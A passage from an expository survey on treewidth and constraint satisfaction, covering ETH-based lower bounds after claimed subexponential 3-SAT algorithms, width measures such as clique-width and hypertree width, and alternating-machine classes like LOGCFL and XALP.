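2. Distribute these variables over the vertices of G, with at most about q = m/γ on each.
3. Divide the constraints into a few groups so that no variable occurs twice in a group. Each group is then a pairing of variables.
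4. For each pair, choose a path in G and copy one variable's value along it, so that the two values meet and the constraint can be checked. The linkage capacity guarantees that no vertex carries more than O(q) values.

Each vertex of G now has at most 3^O(q) possible values, so N is about 2^O(m/γ). An algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than γ would solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(m), contradicting ETH.

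Curticapean shows that treewidth k guarantees a linkage capacity of at least about k/log k, which gives Marx's theorem again. To get specific hard graphs in which no vertex has more than three neighbours, the paper uses a communication network credited to Václav Beneš, which can connect its inputs to its outputs in any order. With 1,024 inputs, the network has 19 layers of 512 switches, or 9,728 in total. The number of connections is therefore smaller than the number of switches by roughly a logarithmic factor.

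This loss is unavoidable in graphs where every vertex has at most three neighbours. Only a few vertices are close to any given one, so in a graph with v vertices most pairs are at least about log v steps apart. Each message uses up capacity at about log v vertices, so the graph can deliver only about v/log v times as many messages as one vertex can carry. The treewidth of such a graph can be proportional to v, so linkage capacity alone cannot prove Marx's conjecture. In almost all graphs whose average number of neighbours per vertex is at least a fixed power of v, linkage capacity is proportional to v, without the logarithmic loss.

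### What supports the bound now

Since 3-SAT has an algorithm that takes time 2^o(m), neither proof leads to a contradiction any more. The bound may still be true, but proving it would require another premise.

The argument from grids still shows, assuming FPT ≠ W[1], that the exponent must grow without limit, but not how fast. Brunner and colleagues use the Satisfiability Hypothesis to recover many other ETH bounds with a small loss, but it cannot replace ETH in this proof. Marx's theorem allows an arbitrary factor f(G), so the proof has to keep G, and with it k, very small compared with m. The resulting saving for 3-SAT is less than any fixed power of m, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis permits.

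The k × k Clique Hypothesis gives a stronger bound. Molter reports that it rules out finding a clique of s vertices in time f(s) · n^o(s). *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) notes that finding a clique with one vertex from each of s groups is essentially a constraint problem whose graph is complete. For complete graphs, the exponent must therefore grow in proportion to the treewidth. The same holds for square grids, because the encoding above turns the search for a clique of s vertices into a problem on a grid of treewidth s.

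For other classes the known bound is weaker. Kern, Firbas and Sorge (2026), in *Algorithms and Complexity of Connectivity Switching in Graphs*, consider the search for a pattern with e edges in a larger graph, where each vertex of the pattern has its own set of candidates. This is a constraint problem with the pattern as its constraint graph. Marx showed that, under ETH, no algorithm solves it in time f(e) · n^o(e/log e). If the k × k Clique Hypothesis is assumed instead of ETH, the best bound they know rules out only f(e) · n^o(√e). This bound follows from the hardness of finding cliques, since a clique with e edges has about √(2e) vertices.

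For an arbitrary class of unbounded treewidth, one can combine the grid encoding with linkage. A capacity of about k is enough for a √k × √k grid, which can encode the search for a clique of √k vertices. This should give an exponent of at least about √k, up to logarithmic factors.

Getting back to k/log k is hard because both proofs start from a problem in which each variable has only a few constraints. In the k × k Clique problem, any two rows may constrain each other, which means many more pairs have to meet. Restricting the problem to instances in which only a few pairs of rows constrain each other would not help, because OpenAI's method speeds up those instances. Marx's bound for every class therefore currently has no established hypothesis to support it.

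### The same question for probabilistic inference

In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2008), Venkat Chandrasekaran, Nathan Srebro and Prahladh Harsha asked whether some graphs of large treewidth make probabilistic inference easy. They concluded that no inference algorithm runs in time polynomial in the treewidth on any sequence of graphs with growing treewidth.

This relied on two assumptions. The first is that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if the algorithm receives a short hint that depends only on the length of the input (NP ⊄ P/poly). The hint is needed because it may be hard to find the grid inside a given graph. The second was the grid theorem with a polynomial bound, which was still unproved in 2008. Chekuri and Chuzhoy have since proved it, so only the assumption about hints remains, and the refutation of ETH does not affect it. The conclusion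 is weaker than Marx's in one respect, because it rules out k^c for every constant c but not a running time such as 2^√k.

Bayesian networks need a separate argument because their tables must be conditional probabilities. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) translates constraint problems into such networks. Each variable of the constraint problem becomes a network variable whose values are equally likely. Each constraint becomes a yes/no variable that is "yes" exactly when the values of its two parents are allowed together. A final variable is "yes" when all the constraints hold, so the probability of that "yes" is the fraction of assignments that are solutions. In the paper's example, four variables with three values each have 81 assignments, three of which are solutions, so the probability is 1/27.

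The constraints are hard to combine without raising the treewidth too much. If the final variable had all the constraints as parents, they would all become neighbours in the moral graph. Even combining them two at a time in a balanced binary tree can raise the treewidth too much. Kwisthout and colleagues instead combine them along a tree decomposition of the network built so far. Each bag gets a variable that is "yes" if all the constraints in that bag and the bags below it hold. This adds at most three to the treewidth.

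The translation and Marx's theorem together show that if ETH holds, no algorithm for arbitrary Bayesian networks runs in time f(G) · N^o(k/log k), where G is now the moral graph and k its treewidth. The bound holds even for deciding whether a probability is greater than zero, so it also holds for approximating the probability within some factor.

The theorem concerns algorithms that must accept every network. Kwisthout and colleagues note that it leaves open whether special classes, such as networks with planar moral graphs, allow faster inference. The translation adds variables and edges, so the resulting network may fall outside the original class.

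Only Marx's theorem needed ETH, and the translation works without it. Starting from complete constraint graphs, the k × k Clique Hypothesis rules out a running time of f(k) · N^o(k) for arbitrary networks, which is slightly stronger than the original bound. FPT ≠ W[1] alone still rules out f(k) times a fixed power of N. Junction trees are consistent with this. For a fixed width, their running time is linear in the number of variables, but it also includes the number of values per variable raised to the power k + 1, and that number can grow with N.

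## Easy problems that have large treewidth

By Grohe's theorem, any class of constraint graphs with large treewidth has some hard choice of constraints. Many particular problems on such graphs are still easy, because of properties that the graph does not show or that the theorem does not fix. In several of the cases below, a message much shorter than the usual table of 2^k entries carries the same information across a wide boundary.

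### Dense graphs with few kinds of vertices

A complete graph on n vertices has treewidth n − 1, yet its largest independent set obviously has one vertex. A measure called clique-width captures why such graphs are easy. It counts the labels needed to build a graph with these operations:

- create a vertex with some label;
- put two finished graphs side by side;
- join every vertex with label i to every vertex with label j;
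- change every label i to j.

Two labels are enough to build a complete graph on n vertices. We start with one vertex labelled 1. To add another vertex, we create it with label 2, join it to every vertex labelled 1, and change its label to 1. The clique-width is therefore 2 for every n ≥ 2.

Vertices with the same label get the same neighbours in all later steps, so an algorithm does not need to distinguish them. For independent set, it stores a table that gives, for each set of labels, the size of the largest independent set that uses exactly those labels. Joining labels i and j rules out every entry whose set contains both. With k labels the table has 2^k entries, however many vertices have edges to the rest of the graph.

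Suppose two groups, each of 500 people, want to send as many guests as possible to a party, but everyone in one group refuses to meet anyone in the other. The conflict graph has treewidth at least 500. But the first group needs to report only the size of its largest possible guest list, because guests can come from only one group.

Rank-width measures nearly the same thing as clique-width and is easier to compute. We place the graph's vertices at the leaves of a tree in which every inner node has three neighbours. Each edge of the tree divides the vertices into two groups. For each edge, we write a matrix with a row for each vertex in one group, a column for each vertex in the other, and a 1 wherever the two are adjacent in the graph and a 0 elsewhere. The width of the tree is the largest rank of these matrices modulo 2, and the rank-width of the graph is the smallest width of any such tree.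 In a complete graph every entry is 1, so the rank-width is 1. A class of graphs has bounded rank-width exactly when it has bounded clique-width, although clique-width can be exponentially larger. For any fixed r, a polynomial-time algorithm can test whether the rank-width is at most r.

Bounded treewidth implies bounded clique-width, so clique-width covers more graphs, but bounding it makes fewer problems easy. Bruno Courcelle, Johann Makowsky and Udi Rotics extended Courcelle's theorem to graphs of bounded clique-width, but only for formulas without variables for sets of edges. Expressing Hamiltonian cycle requires such a variable, and the problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by clique-width. Large grids have large width under all these measures, since an m × m grid has rank-width m − 1.

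Clique-width helps only if every edge has the same meaning. In a general constraint problem on a complete graph, each pair of variables can have its own list of allowed combinations, and then no two variables are interchangeable. One example is the search for a clique with one vertex from each of k groups.

### Constraints on many variables

Suppose a problem has 50 variables with ten values each and several hundred small constraints. If we add one constraint on all 50 variables that allows only three combinations of values, the constraint graph becomes complete and its treewidth is 49. Some bag must then contain all 50 variables, and a full table over it would have 10^50 entries. But the problem is now trivial, because we can check the three combinations against the other constraints one by one.

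The difficulty here depends on the number of partial solutions for each bag, while treewidth limits only the number of variables in it. Marx states that, given a tree decomposition and a list of at most C partial solutions for each bag, one can solve the problem in time polynomial in C and the input size. A constraint can shorten a bag's list even if the bag contains only some of the constraint's variables. In Marx's example, a constraint on four variables allows five combinations, which leave only the pairs (1,4), (2,3) and (5,5) for the first two variables.

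Several measures guarantee short lists of partial solutions. They use the problem's hypergraph, in which each edge is the set of variables in one constraint. If each constraint allows at most N combinations of values, and w constraints together contain every variable in a bag, then the bag has at most N^w partial solutions. The generalised hypertree width is the smallest w for which some tree decomposition has every bag covered by at most w constraints. Hypertree width, which Georg Gottlob, Nicola Leone and Francesco Scarcello introduced, adds a technical condition on the tree. The condition increases the width by at most a factor of about three, and it allows a polynomial-time algorithm to find a decomposition of width at most w, if one exists, for any fixed w. The problem with 50 variables has hypertree width 1.

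Fractional hypertree width gives a better bound by allowing fractions of constraints in the cover. Each constraint gets a weight, and the constraints containing any given variable of the bag must have a total weight of at least 1. If the weights add up to w and each constraint allows at most N combinations of values, the bag has at most N^w partial solutions. Suppose three variables a, b and c have constraints on the pairs ab, bc and ac. Covering them with whole constraints takes two constraints, which gives the bound N². Giving all three constraints a weight of 1/2 lowers the bound to N^1.5. For N = 10,000, the bound falls from 100 million to one million, which is the exact number of partial solutions if each variable has 100 values and every pair is allowed.

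Sometimes no single decomposition is good for all combinations of values, but we can divide the combinations into cases and use a different decomposition for each case. Take a cycle of four variables a, b, c and d, with constraints on ab, bc, cd and da that each allow N pairs. The useful decompositions have the bags {a,b,c} and {a,c,d}, or {b,c,d} and {a,b,d}. Either can require about N² partial solutions. Call a value of b or d heavy if it occurs with more than √N values of c. Then b and d each have at most √N heavy values.

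- If neither b nor d has a heavy value, we use the first decomposition. Each of the N pairs ab extends to at most √N values of c, and so does each of the N pairs da.
- If b or d has a heavy value, we use the second decomposition. Both of its bags contain b and d. If b is heavy, for example, we combine its √N possible values with the N pairs cd and the N pairs da.

In every case, each list has at most N^1.5 entries. The submodular width of this cycle is 1.5, while its fractional hypertree width is 2.

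The definition of submodular width uses functions that assign a value to every set of variables. The empty set has value 0, the variables of any one constraint have value at most 1, and adding variables never lowers the value. The function must also be submodular, meaning that the values of A ∪ B and A ∩ B add up to no more than the values of A and B. The value plays the role of the exponent of N. For each function, we choose the tree decomposition whose largest bag value is smallest. The submodular width is the highest value we get in this way over all the functions. For fractional hypertree width, we have to choose the decomposition before we know the function. Marx proved that problems are fixed-parameter tractable, with their hypergraph as the parameter, if the submodular width is bounded. He also proved that, assuming ETH, no class of hypergraphs with unbounded submodular width has this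 property.

All these measures need constraints given as lists of allowed combinations. A clause with 50 literals allows 2^50 − 1 combinations, which is too many to list. For clauses, we can instead draw a graph that joins each clause to its variables. A single long clause then forms a star, which has treewidth 1. Dias and Lima note in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that counting satisfying assignments is fixed-parameter tractable in the treewidth of this graph too. For other constraints, we can lower the treewidth by adding variables. To require that x₁, ..., xₙ have an even sum, we can introduce a running total modulo 2 after each variable. Each total depends only on the previous total and one x, so the treewidth falls from n − 1 to 2.

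### The kind of constraint

In one problem, each edge of a graph has a variable that is 0 or 1, and each vertex specifies whether the variables on its edges must have an even or an odd sum. A triangle where all three sums must be odd has no solution, because adding the three sums counts every edge twice and gives an even number, but three odd numbers have an odd sum. On a large random graph with a few edges per vertex, the treewidth of this problem is proportional to its size. Gaussian elimination still solves it in polynomial time, because each requirement is a linear equation modulo 2.

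The method is still variable elimination. To remove x, we take one equation that contains x and add it to every other equation that contains it. The message over k boundary variables is then a system of equations. At most k of them are independent, and each takes k + 1 bits. For k = 100, the message has at most 10,100 bits, while a table would have 2^100 entries.

In 2-SAT, where each clause has at most two literals, the set of clauses stays small for a similar reason. When the Davis–Putnam algorithm eliminates a variable, it combines two clauses into one that also has at most two literals, and k variables allow only 2k² clauses with one or two literals, or 20,000 for k = 100. With three literals per clause, the same step can produce a clause with four literals, then longer ones, and the number of possible clauses grows exponentially with k.

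Both examples have an operation that combines solutions into another solution, one variable at a time. For linear equations modulo 2, we can add any three solutions. For 2-SAT, we can take the majority value of any three solutions. Each solution makes at least one of a clause's two literals true, so one of the literals is true in at least two of the three solutions, and the majority satisfies the clause. This can fail for a clause with three literals, because each solution might make only one literal true, a different one each time, and the majority then makes all three false.

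A polymorphism is an operation that always turns solutions into solutions, and polymorphisms determine exactly which kinds of constraint are easy. Fix a finite domain and a finite set of relations that constraints may use, and allow any constraint graph. Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved in 2017 that the resulting problem is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. It is solvable in polynomial time if the relations have a polymorphism on two or more inputs whose result, when all inputs but one are equal, does not depend on which input differs. Otherwise it is NP-complete. Majority and addition of three values both have this property. Thomas Schaefer had proved the case of two-value domains in 1978, and Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi had conjectured the general theorem in the 1990s.

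This theorem is the counterpart of Grohe's, which restricts the graph and allows any relations. Neither theorem covers problems that restrict both. The dichotomy also concerns only whether a solution exists, not how many there are. A consistent linear system with k free variables has 2^k solutions, so they are easy to count, but counting the solutions of a 2-SAT formula is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

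### Planar graphs and minus signs

A perfect matching is a set of edges that touches every vertex exactly once. If the squares of a chessboard are vertices and edges join squares that share a side, the perfect matchings are the ways to cover the board with dominoes. Counting perfect matchings is #P-complete for general graphs, but in 1961 Pieter Kasteleyn, and independently Neville Temperley and Michael Fisher, found how to count them on grids. Kasteleyn later extended the method to all planar graphs.

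If the vertices are black and white with edges only between different colours, we can write a matrix with a row for each black vertex, a column for each white vertex and a 1 for each edge. A perfect matching is a choice of one 1 from every row and every column, and the permanent of the matrix counts these choices. No fast way to compute permanents is known in general. The determinant has the same terms, some with a minus sign, and Gaussian elimination computes it quickly. Kasteleyn's idea is to change some of the 1s to −1s so that their signs cancel those of the determinant.

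On a 2 × 2 board, both black squares are adjacent to both white ones, so all four entries of the matrix are 1. The determinant is 1 · 1 − 1 · 1 = 0, although there are two ways to place the dominoes. If we change the last entry to −1, the determinant becomes −1 − 1 = −2, and its absolute value is the correct count. On a larger board, putting a minus sign on the vertical edges in every second column is enough. For an 8 × 8 board, a 32 × 32 determinant then gives 12,988,816 coverings.

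For a 100 × 100 board, dynamic programming along a boundary of 100 squares needs tables with about 2^100 entries. Computing the determinant takes roughly 10^11 arithmetic operations. Gaussian elimination keeps only about k² numbers for a boundary of k squares, because the count for every way of covering the boundary can be computed from them.

Signs of this kind exist for every planar graph but not for some non-planar ones, such as the graph with three black and three white vertices and all nine edges between them. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* claims to prove VP ≠ VNP, which would imply that polynomially many additions and multiplications over ordinary numbers cannot compute the permanent, so no other arithmetic shortcut would work for the general case. Planarity also doesn't make every problem easy. Deciding whether a planar graph has a 3-colouring is still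 NP-complete.

### Weak links

The constraints in the examples so far hold strictly, but in many real systems the parts influence one another only slightly. Treewidth counts even a slight influence as a full edge. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls such systems nearly decomposable. Its example is a well-insulated building whose rooms are divided into cubicles. The walls between rooms let some heat through, and the thin partitions between cubicles let through much more. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in each room soon reach a common temperature, but the rooms take much longer to even out. In the short run, one can study each room separately. In the long run, each room affects the others only through its average temperature. If every room shares walls with many others, the graph can have large treewidth, but the average temperature of each room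 is still enough to describe the slow changes well.

Statistical physics and computer science have an exact version of this idea, called correlation decay. Take a path and choose one of its independent sets at random, with equal probabilities. We ask how likely the first vertex is to be in the set, and how much the answer changes if someone tells us about a vertex further along:

| Distance | If the far vertex is in the set | If it is not | Difference |
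|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.385 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.385 | 0.381 | 0.004 |

Each further step along the path divides the influence by about 2.6. A path has treewidth 1, but in 2006 Dror Weitz proved that the influence also shrinks exponentially with distance on every graph in which no vertex has more than five neighbours. Such graphs can have treewidth proportional to n.

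This makes it possible to count independent sets approximately. If a graph has Z independent sets, a random one is empty with probability 1/Z. We can compute this probability by going through the vertices in order and multiplying the probabilities that each is absent, given that all earlier ones are absent. For two vertices joined by an edge, the independent sets are the empty set and the two single vertices, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/2, and their product is 1/3. On a large graph, Weitz estimates each probability from the vertices within a distance proportional to log n, following all paths from the vertex up to that length. The number of these paths is polynomial in n, so the method can estimate Z to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time.

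The method stops working once vertices can have six neighbours, because distant vertices can still have a noticeable influence. Allan Sly proved that no efficient approximation exists for six or more neighbours unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

The weak links help only with the approximate count. On graphs where every vertex has three neighbours, counting independent sets exactly is still #P-complete, and finding a largest one is NP-hard. Correlation decay describes a typical independent set, but the largest ones are rare and can require coordinated choices at distant vertices. Similarly, a constraint that forbids very few combinations hardly changes an average but may forbid the only solution.

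### Counting by cancellation

The algorithms that refuted ETH need no special structure and count solutions even for random formulas, which have no small separators. Dias and Lima prove that a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and more than three clauses per variable almost certainly has treewidth proportional to n. However one divides the variables into two groups of at least n/3 each, at least a third of the clauses contain variables from both groups. A small separator would need to have a variable in each of these clauses, but so few variables do not occur in enough clauses. On benchmark formulas with 250 variables, the min-fill heuristic gave an average upper bound of 171 on the treewidth, and the best lower bounds averaged about 41.

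Dias and Lima explain the first of the two methods in OpenAI's paper with three switches and the rules "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. To count them, we score each rule 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not, multiply the two scores, and add up the products over all eight settings. The score of "x or y" is x + y − xy, where x and y are 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off.

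The two rules share switch 2, so we cannot count the settings for each rule separately. The method therefore changes the problem gradually, using a number T as a dial. Wherever the second rule reads switch 2, we let it read

(1 − T) · switch 2 + T · switch 3.

At T = 0, nothing has changed. At T = 1, the rule becomes "switch 3 or switch 3", which removes the link to switch 2. At any other T, the scores can be fractions, so the total is no longer a count, but it is linear in T. The settings with switch 2 on contribute 4 − 2T and those with switch 2 off contribute 1, so the total is 5 − 2T.

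An algorithm can find the number of good settings without this formula. At T = 1 it can count the two parts separately. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the total is 3 · 1 = 3. The algorithm also needs the slope of the line at T = 1. As T grows, the reading changes at the rate "switch 3 minus switch 2", which involves both parts again. But we can split this difference into two terms and sum each over all settings. Each sum is then a product of two separate sums, one for each part. The first term gives 0 and the second gives −2 · 1, so the slope is −2. Going back from T = 1 to T = 0 raises the total from 3 to 5, the number of good settings.

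With many switches, the total is a polynomial in T of higher degree, and the algorithm needs its value and several rates of change at several positions of the dial. A single position cannot remove every link of a tangled formula. The method therefore allows each group of switches to publish a few summaries, such as how many of its switches are on, and the rules of other groups may read these. The work at each position has three sources:

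- counting within one group, which doubles with every added switch;
- trying every combination of values for the summaries;
- computing the rates of change, whose cost grows quickly with their number.

Smaller groups require more summaries, and using fewer summaries or positions requires more rates of change. OpenAI's construction balances the three so that each takes time 2^o(n). The groups contain a slowly shrinking fraction of the variables.

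This balance does not take advantage of easy formulas. Dias and Lima study the simplest version of the method, which scores each clause directly, and count the steps it actually carries out. On a chain of a million variables, where each clause links two consecutive ones, it needs at least about 2^80 steps. Variable elimination handles the same chain in a few million steps. They also show that the number of steps this version takes is at least exponential in the square root of the treewidth, so treewidth still affects its running time. OpenAI's sharper versions are not subject to this lower bound.

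The second method in OpenAI's paper, which gives the paper's best bound, and Anthropic's algorithm both work with networks of tables. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) sets up such a network with a vertex for each variable and each clause, and a bit on each edge between them. A variable's table contains 1 where all the bits on its edges agree, a clause's table contains 1 where its bits satisfy the clause, and all other entries are 0. Multiplying all the tables and summing over all the bits gives the number of satisfying assignments. Ordinary elimination computes this sum in a fixed order, and on a wide network every order produces a huge table.

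Anthropic's algorithm avoids committing to one order, as Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. It groups the clauses into clusters and gives each cluster its own copy of the bits it shares with others. The requirement that the copies agree is a product of equality tests. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Arrange the clusters in a square grid.
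2. Rewrite the equality tests as a sum of simpler terms, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, that add up to exactly the same function.
3. For each term, merge the clusters either by rows or by columns, whichever is cheaper for that term.
4. Solve the smaller network that results by the same method, and add up the results with their signs.

The signed total of the terms counts the solutions, but no single term counts a meaningful part of them. Signed sums already help with four tables in which each pair shares its own variable with N values. Trying every combination takes N^6 steps, and combining the tables in any order takes at least N^4. Majdoddin shows that signed sums reduce this to about N^3.93, given the latest bounds for matrix multiplication.

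Each level of the recursion lowers the exponent by a factor of about √2 but at least squares the number of clusters required. Halving the exponent takes two levels, which raises that number to at least its fourth power. This is why the exponent n shrinks only by a factor of about √log n, and why the inputs have to be so large.

Dias and Lima worked out the constants in OpenAI's second method. For a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proven bound on the running time stays above 2^n unless the number of variables and clauses exceeds 2^(1.03 × 10^9). For random 3-SAT with 4.26 clauses per variable, where the hardest formulas lie, the number of variables must exceed 2^(5.3 × 10^11). For comparison, the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Szeider found that the method does not differ from exhaustive search below 2^131071 variables and clauses.

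Anthropic's bound beats exhaustive search from about 2^8000 clauses if there is one clause per variable. Majdoddin estimates that it beats the best other counting algorithms from 2^33858 clauses, or from about 2^420 with better choices inside the same recursion. For general 3-SAT, the improved estimate is still 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. Better constants would not make the method practical, because no algorithm that merges clusters on grids in this way can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

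## Small-memory workers in a tree as a model of computation

Dynamic programming on a tree decomposition stores tables, and at width 40 a single table can fill a hard disk. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, has a model of computation that uses a tree of many workers with very little memory instead of tables. Each worker receives a claim, guesses how to justify it, and passes smaller claims to the workers below.

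### Guessing and splitting

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer defined this model, the alternating machine, in *Alternation* (1981). Besides doing ordinary calculation, a worker can guess or split. When it guesses, it has several ways to continue and accepts if at least one of them leads to acceptance. When it splits, it starts several new workers and accepts only if all of them accept. A worker communicates only with the worker that started it and the workers it starts, and it reports back only "accept" or "reject". Any worker can look up a symbol of the input by writing down its position, so the input doesn't have to fit into its memory.

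For example, a tree of workers can check the grammar of "dogs chase cats". The first worker receives the claim that words 1 to 3 form a sentence. It guesses that the sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, with the break after word 1. One new worker checks that word 1 is a noun phrase. Another checks that words 2 and 3 form a verb phrase by splitting them into a verb and a noun phrase. Each claim consists of two positions and a grammatical category. In a text of a million words, two positions take 40 bits, and about two million claims are enough to justify the whole text.

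### What such a tree can solve

The grammar example stays within two limits. Each worker has O(log n) bits of memory for an input of length n, and the number of claims in the accepting tree is polynomial in n. Walter Ruzzo proved in 1980 that the problems solvable within these limits are exactly the class LOGCFL. It consists of the problems that an algorithm with O(log n) bits of memory can translate into parsing with a context-free grammar, the kind of grammar used above. Chandra and colleagues determined what happens under other limits:

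| Memory per worker | Limit on the tree | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| O(log n) | polynomial number of claims | LOGCFL |
| O(log n) | none | P (polynomial time) |
| polynomial | polynomial time along each branch | PSPACE (polynomial memory) |
| polynomial | none | EXPTIME (exponential time) |

A tree of workers with O(log n) bits of memory each can solve only problems in P, however large the tree is. O(log n) bits can express only polynomially many different claims, so an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm can list them all and repeatedly mark any claim that follows from those already marked.

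Conversely, such a tree can check any polynomial-time computation. The claims have the form "after step t, cell j of the memory contains the symbol z". Four symbols from the previous step determine z. The worker guesses them, checks that they produce z, and starts one worker to check each guess. A computation of 1,000 steps has about a million pairs of t and j, but the tree can have 4^1000 workers because many of them check the same claim. LOGCFL excludes trees of this size, so it may well be smaller than P, though nobody has proved that it is.

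For PSPACE, one machine can walk through the tree branch by branch, remembering only the branch it is on. Conversely, the workers can simulate a computation with s bits of memory, which can last about 2^s steps. To check that the computation gets from one state to another, a worker guesses the state halfway and starts one worker for each half. After about s rounds of halving, each claim covers a single step. Walter Savitch used this method in 1970 to replace guessing with a modest amount of extra memory. The result for EXPTIME follows in the same way as the one for P, but with exponentially many claims.

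### One worker for each bag

Constraint problems of fixed treewidth k belong to LOGCFL. A worker at the root bag guesses a value for each variable in the bag and checks the constraints among them. It then starts a worker for each child bag and passes it these values. The new worker guesses values for the variables its bag adds, checks the constraints, and discards any value it no longer needs. Because the bags containing a variable are connected, the workers at those bags all give it the same value. The accepting tree has one worker for each node of the decomposition.

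A worker holds the values of at most two bags and a pointer to its place in the decomposition. If the treewidth k is 10, each variable has 100 possible values and the decomposition has a million nodes, the worker needs about 174 bits of memory. A full table for one bag would have 10^22 entries.

In the six-vertex example, the root worker might colour b red, c green and d blue. The worker for {a,b,c} needs only the colours of b and c, and it guesses blue for a. Dynamic programming instead computes a table for that bag covering all nine colour pairs for b and c, and passes it up the tree.

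The method also works for optimisation if the claims include a number. The claim "some independent set of size 3 avoids b, c and d" splits into three claims, each requiring one vertex from one of the outer bags. *Concurrency Constrained Scheduling with Tree-Like Constraints* (2025) applies this method to scheduling, where a worker needs at most three pairs at any time, each consisting of a boundary assignment and a claimed cost.

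Constraint problems can be as hard as any problem in LOGCFL even when their treewidth is 1. Georg Gottlob, Nicola Leone and Francesco Scarcello proved that answering acyclic database queries, those of hypertree width 1, is LOGCFL-complete. That is, the problem is in LOGCFL, and every other problem in the class can be translated into it using O(log n) bits of memory.

We can see why by describing LOGCFL with circuits. *LogCFL = UAuxPDA(O(log n), poly(n))* (Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) uses a characterisation by H. Venkateswaran, in which a circuit has polynomially many gates in O(log n) layers. An OR gate may have any number of inputs, but an AND gate has at most two. To show that the output is true, we choose a true input at each OR gate and follow both inputs at each AND gate. These choices form a binary tree of polynomial size. If OR and AND layers alternate, we can write a constraint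 problem with one variable for each AND gate in the tree. The variable's value is the circuit gate used at that position. The constraint between a variable and its left child requires the child's gate to be an input of the OR gate that is the left input of the parent's gate, and similarly on the right. The constraint graph is a tree, but each variable can have as many values as the circuit has gates, so the difficulty comes from the number of values.

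A true output usually has many such trees of choices. Pavan and Vinodchandran proved that every LOGCFL problem nevertheless has a machine with at most one accepting run. The machine assigns weights to the gates and looks for the lightest tree. The weights shrink by a factor of six with each layer down, while the number of gates in the tree at most doubles, so the lower gates cannot outweigh a large difference at the top. The proof gives polynomially many ways to assign weights, and for any input at least three quarters of them leave a single lightest tree. OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra found this extension of a method that William Hoza had used for machines without splitting.

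### Treewidth as a parameter

If k is not fixed, the memory grows with it. *On the Complexity of Problems on Tree-structured Graphs* (Bodlaender, Groenland and colleagues, 2022) defines the class XALP for this case. Each worker has f(k) · log n bits of memory, and the tree has at most f(k) · poly(n) steps.

They also described XALP with a single worker that can guess and has a stack. The stack is an unlimited pile of notes, and the worker can read only the top one. Before entering the first branch of the tree, the worker puts its current state on the pile. When the branch accepts, it takes the state back and enters the other branch. Conversely, a tree of workers can imitate this stack machine. Whenever the machine adds a note, a worker guesses the state in which the machine will remove it. One new worker then checks the computation up to the removal, and another checks the rest.

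Constraint problems with constraints on pairs of variables are XALP-complete with treewidth as the parameter. The proof turns any computation by a tree of small-memory workers into a constraint problem of small treewidth:

1. Rearrange the computation so that its tree has a shape known in advance.
2. Divide each worker's memory into f(k) blocks of log n bits.
3. For each step of the computation, create one variable per block. Its value gives the contents of the block and the worker's current position in the input.
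4. Add constraints which ensure that the blocks at each step fit together and that each step follows from the one before. The constraints also take account of the input symbol at the worker's current position.

Each bag holds the variables of two consecutive steps, so the treewidth is at most 2f(k) − 1. Small treewidth and small-memory workers in a tree therefore describe the same problems, if variables can take polynomially many values and the parameter can grow to some function of its old value.

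List colouring is also XALP-complete, which describes its hardness more exactly than W[1]-hardness does. Bodlaender and colleagues prove the same for a flow problem in which every pipe must be either full or empty. For this problem, a worker must store the difference between inflow and outflow at each vertex of its bag. Dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges between them as possible is XALP-complete when the parameter is clique-width instead of treewidth, and the worker keeps a count for each label. The tree version of bandwidth, which places the vertices on a rooted tree instead of a line, is also XALP-complete, according to *On a tree-based variant of bandwidth and forbidding simple topological minors* (2025).

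Independent set needs one bit per vertex in a bag, so a worker with k · log₂ n bits can handle a bag of k · log₂ n vertices. That is about 60 if k is 3 and the graph has a million vertices. Independent set and dominating set are XALP-complete when the parameter is the treewidth divided by log n.

Path decompositions lead to the class XNLP, in which a single guessing worker has the same memory but no stack. One complete problem is to decide whether k finite automata, each with n states, all accept some short word in common. The worker guesses the word letter by letter and remembers the current state of each automaton. In *The Primal Pathwidth SETH*, Lampis (2024) proved that pw-SETH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves a version of this problem in time n^((1−ε)k).

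### Making a deep tree shallow

If a decomposition is a row of a million bags, a message from one end has to pass through all of them to reach the other. Hans Bodlaender and Torben Hagerup proved that any tree decomposition of width k can be turned into one with depth O(log n) and width at most 3k + 2.

One way to do this is to pick a node of the old tree, which cuts the tree into pieces, and repeat within each piece. The new bag for a piece is the union of the bag of the node picked there and the bags of any earlier picked nodes that border the piece. If at most two earlier picked nodes border each piece, each new bag has at most 3(k + 1) vertices.

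To keep at most two picked nodes on the border of each piece, we find a node c that would cut the piece into parts of at most half its size. If at most one picked node borders the piece, we pick c. If two do, we pick the node nearest to c on the path between them. The part containing c then has only one picked node on its border, so we can halve it in the next step, and every other part is already at most half the size of the piece. The depth is therefore at most about 2 log₂ n. For a row of a million bags, it is about 20.

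With yes/no variables and k = 10, the greater width increases a table's size from 2,048 entries to as many as 8.6 billion. But a worker that holds a single assignment needs room for only 33 values instead of 11.

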